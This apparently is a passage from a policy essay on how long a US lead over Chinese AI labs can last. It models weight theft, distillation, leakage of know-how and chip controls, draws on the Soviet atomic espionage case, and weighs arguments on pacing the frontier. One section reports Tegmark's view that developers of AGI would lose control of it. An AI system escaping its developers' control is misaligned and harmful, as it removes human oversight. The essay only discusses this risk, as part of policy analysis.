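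OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels in December 2026, and stopping the Chinese state requires the fourth or fifth. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who estimated that even after a crash security program by the companies, China could probably still steal AGI weights if it made that its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would cut the chance below ten percent. *Security*, a talk by a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, describes a cross-industry group of about 40 people that wants to give US labs the option of the highest level within three years, an option no lab has today.

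How long a lead the US needs depends on what it uses the lead for. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with Anthropic's restricted Mythos model than in all of 2025, so a few months can be enough for defending software. Making superhuman AI safe may take far longer. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, and that the US lead is "nowhere near that long". Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors pausing AI research and negotiating with China.

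### The fastest channel sets the delay

Suppose a Chinese lab can match a new American model in any of four ways. Stealing and running the weights takes 1 month. Training on the model's answers takes 6 months, using know-how from former employees of US labs takes 9, and working from public knowledge takes 12. These numbers are invented. The lab uses the quickest way available, so its delay is:

$$D = \min(D_{\text{weights}},\ D_{\text{distillation}},\ D_{\text{know-how}},\ D_{\text{independent}})$$

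How long a Chinese lab takes to match a US model depends on the fastest channel still open to it. If the weights are easy to steal, it can match the model in a month, so stopping distillation gains nothing. Securing the weights raises the delay to 6 months, and stopping distillation as well raises it to 9. Even perfect security can't raise it past 12.

The lags researchers have measured between US and Chinese models are consistent with no Chinese company selling a stolen American model, since such a product would trail the original by only weeks. They don't rule out an intelligence service secretly using one.

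The model is too simple in one important way, because labs combine channels. A developer can train on Claude's answers, hire someone from OpenAI and read DeepSeek's papers in the same month. A better model treats each channel as a saving in the computing power the follower needs. If distillation halves it (*s*<sub>d</sub> = 2) and carried know-how cuts it by a third (*s*<sub>k</sub> = 1.5), the lag becomes:

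$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{R}{s_d\, s_k}\right)}{\ln 11.6}$$

With an elevenfold American advantage, the two models give these delays:

| What the US lab closes | Delay if only the fastest channel counts | Delay if the savings combine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 month | 1 month |
| Distillation only | 1 month | 1 month |
| Theft of weights | 6 months | 6.4 months |
| Theft of weights and carried know-how | 6 months | 8.3 months |
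| Theft of weights and distillation | 9 months | 9.8 months |
| All three | 12 months | 11.7 months |

If the savings combine, slowing the flow of know-how helps even while distillation continues. The answer is probably closer to the last column, since no lab relies on a single channel.

Every channel also depends on chips. Doubling the American chip advantage to 22 to one adds 3.4 months to each of the last four rows in the last column, the same as stopping distillation. Even a thief needs chips to run a stolen model for many users, so a shortage would make the 1-month delay longer for a company than for a small team of hackers.

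Theft is also a matter of chance. If China stole one AI model in four, the average delay in the fastest-channel model would be a little under 5 months. That average would mislead a planner, because the stolen AI model could be the one that mattered most.

### What Soviet spies saved

The Soviet atomic bomb is the usual historical comparison, and a useful one because historians have estimated how long the project would have taken without spies. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, a few weeks after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the design. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949.

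The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the American project. By that estimate, espionage saved the Soviets roughly two or three years. In 1951 the congressional committee on atomic energy estimated that it saved them at least 18 months. Soviet physicists tested a better bomb of their own design in September 1951, which supports the idea that they could have built one without Klaus Fuchs's intelligence.

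A shortage of uranium limited how much espionage could help the Soviet bomb project. Even with stolen blueprints, engineers had to find the ore, build reactors and produce enough plutonium. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly thought that uranium captured in Germany had by itself saved about a year. Chips play a similar role in AI, which is a reason to guard them more closely than ideas.

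The United States also revealed a lot openly. The bombing of Hiroshima showed Soviet scientists that an atomic bomb was possible. Days later the US government published the Smyth Report, an account of how the bomb project had worked, and they studied it closely.

If the estimates are right, espionage cut the time the Soviet Union needed to build a bomb by about a third or more. If stolen know-how had shortened China's lag in AI by a third, a lag of six months today would have been nine without it. The comparison is loose and covers only methods, such as the bomb design Fuchs gave Moscow. Model weights are the finished product, and Aschenbrenner compares losing them to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos.

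Aschenbrenner draws a lesson from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite wrongly, and with no published result to check his against, the German project chose heavy water, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out in 1941 that impurities could explain Bothe's result, and army officials judged graphite of the necessary purity too expensive. Fermi's silence may have helped, but probably less than Aschenbrenner thinks.

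The atomic case suggests that a lead is harder to use than to get. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs for four years, far longer than any lead in AI. In 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused and blockaded Berlin two years later. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947. AI may be different, because a developer can copy a finished model onto as many chips as it has.

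### If the labs had locked down early

Aschenbrenner thought labs could protect their secrets. He estimated that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet and monitor them closely. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though, as several people told him, an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. He thought it was worth slowing the labs' progress by a tenth to keep the rest out of Chinese hands. No company wants to slow down unless its rivals do too, so he argued that all of them should.

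He valued the secrets at 10 to 100 times the computing power. Under the formula, that gives a lag of 11 to 23 months, close to the one to two years he wanted. If he was right about their value, a lab that kept its secrets could have had the lead he described.

Later events make that value doubtful. He expected the decisive secret to be whatever followed plain language models, with reinforcement learning among the candidates, and he thought China would be stuck without it. OpenAI kept the training recipe for o1, its first such model, secret, but selling o1 inevitably showed every competitor that the idea worked. DeepSeek released R1 only 130 days after o1, and it trained R1-Zero without a teacher model.

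Early security might still have helped. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what hints its researchers had, and US labs have published less each year, so later secrets may last longer. But Aschenbrenner proposed protecting weights and algorithmic secrets, not the models' answers, which US officials now consider the main leak. Even the strictest lockdown in 2024 would have let customers query the models.

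Security at that level also slows the safety research that a lead is supposed to make time for. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security able to stop state attackers would slow this research a lot, along with everything else. A lab that gained three months of lead but lost four months of safety research to access restrictions and approvals would be worse off.

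Earlier security work would at least have left the labs better prepared for 2026, when their models became worth stealing for use in hacking. Aschenbrenner warned that protecting model weights takes years of preparation. Lohn suggests that Congress could still push AI companies to improve security by demanding proof of it before granting the energy, financing and regulatory relief they want.

### Guarding the chips

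The second route accepts that ideas will spread and tries to keep the computing power needed to use them scarce. Anthropic argues that better methods don't make up for missing chips, because the experiments needed to find those methods also require chips, and that the leader's advantage will grow as models do more of the research. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's total computing power falls from about 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled US chips to China "huge, really huge".

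This position has a real advantage over secrecy. It doesn't depend on the loyalty of every employee, and it survives partial failure.

Yet the controls date from October 2022, and the lag has stayed between a few months and most of a year since 2024. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs kept up through smuggled chips, rented chips abroad and distillation, and that the lead would grow to 12 to 24 months if the government closed those loopholes. Because Anthropic competes with these labs, its forecast needs testing more than most, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips offers a test. If Anthropic is right, the lag should grow during 2027. If it stays near four months while Chinese labs lose access to chips abroad, their independent work contributed more than Anthropic claims.

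Chip controls probably can't preserve the US lead forever. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is less certain after that, because China becomes more likely to catch up in chipmaking over time. The US would therefore have to use a lead that depends on chips by around the end of the decade.

### Keeping the best models off the market

Withholding the best models from sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos, stops distillation but not leakage through people who change jobs. Lohn points out that withholding them also gives China more reason to steal them.

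Lost sales also pay for fewer chips. In the combined model above, a lab gains from withholding only if the share of its computing budget that it keeps, *f*, multiplied by the saving that distillation gives its rivals, is greater than one:

$$f \times s_d > 1$$

If distillation halves a rival's needs, the lab comes out ahead as long as it keeps more than half its budget. If distillation cuts those needs by only a sixth (*s*<sub>d</sub> = 1.2), the lab has to keep more than 83 percent. The true saving is unknown, but Nathan Lambert thinks it is shrinking, so the second case may be more realistic for a lab that depends on sales.

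The calculation also assumes that every US lab withholds its models. If only one does, Chinese developers can query the others, as Moonshot reportedly did when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy. In June 2026 the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Moonshot launched Kimi K3 about two weeks after Anthropic's models came back. The interruption doesn't seem to have delayed K3, though three weeks is too short to show much.

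Withholding a model from general release makes more sense when the model is dangerous in the wrong hands than as a general way to stay ahead. The government and selected companies can still use the model, so the country gets some of the benefit of its lead, but the lab gives up most of the revenue.

### A few months may be enough

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. If that continues, a short lead could become a large one. The formula's 11.6-fold yearly growth combines 4.1-fold growth in computing power with a 2.8-fold saving from better methods. If AI tripled the pace at which US labs improve their methods while Chinese labs carried on as before, the American advantage would grow in one year from 11 to one to about 86 to one (11 × 2.8²). A Chinese lab would then need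 22 months at its old pace to reach where the US labs stood at that point, compared with 12 at the start.

On this view, the United States needed only a lead of a few months when the acceleration started and did not have to hold a two-year lead.

Chinese labs would speed up too, though. If they are four months behind, they will have models that speed up research four months after US labs do. Once both sides have them, both progress faster and the lag in months shrinks. If methods improve at triple speed for both countries, effective computing power grows about 90-fold a year, and an elevenfold advantage gives a lag of 6.4 months instead of 12. The same lead in capability then gives the leader about half as much time to be careful.

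A single theft at that moment could also end the lead. Aschenbrenner said the scenario that most kept him up at night was China stealing a model that can do AI research just as the acceleration begins, and using it to catch up from far behind. A lead of months therefore depends more than any other on securing model weights against a state, which the labs can't yet do.

Lifland's group modeled Amodei's proposal that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. The group's median estimate is that requiring this of every US lab from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. A lead of two to eight months might be long enough to allow most of that delay, but it would not allow the years of slowdown that Lifland wants.

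Slowing down may shrink the lead less than Amodei's rule implies. The newsletter post *America First* suggests that slowing US capabilities would probably slow foreign open models too, to the extent that they depend on American ones. A Chinese lab that mostly copies US models would slow down as well, while one that mostly works independently would keep catching up. Leaks therefore both hurt and help anyone who wants time for safety, because they shorten the lead but also make the follower's speed depend on the leader's.

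### Whether a lead would help

Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, rejects the entente altogether. He argues that a US lead would be useless, even if it were attainable and didn't leak, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. The first country to build AGI would lose control of it, and everyone would lose as a result. He calls this a "suicide race", in contrast to an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. On this view, a lead of any length could meet the first three of the four conditions and still fail the last.

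He also thinks that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. Some Chinese researchers do describe being drawn into a race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who expects AI to match his own skills within a year. He keeps working because other companies would build it anyway, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One engineer's post can't show how the Chinese government would act. Lohn thinks China is running a different race, to build cheap models that spread widely. If so, it may care less about the size of an American lead than the entente's supporters assume.

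An overwhelming lead might also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed US companies were close to AGI. A planner who wants a two-year lead therefore has to consider what China would do as it saw that lead coming.

Tegmark proposes instead developing AI tools that people can control, under national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft, and holding back AGI until someone can show that it is safe. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, so his plan does not depend on a US lead. But it would work only if both governments believed that AGI would escape its makers' control, and if each could tell whether the other was building it in secret.

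Amodei has moved part of the way toward Tegmark. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for safety coordination with China and praised the White House for steps toward an incident hotline with Beijing, while insisting on export controls and on not letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Amodei still thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. If so, a one-year lead would matter a great deal, whereas on Tegmark's view it would only determine which country made the mistake. Lifland would pause and negotiate first, and fall back on a lead only if China is determined to race. Even that fallback requires a lead, because he would then have the United States develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China.
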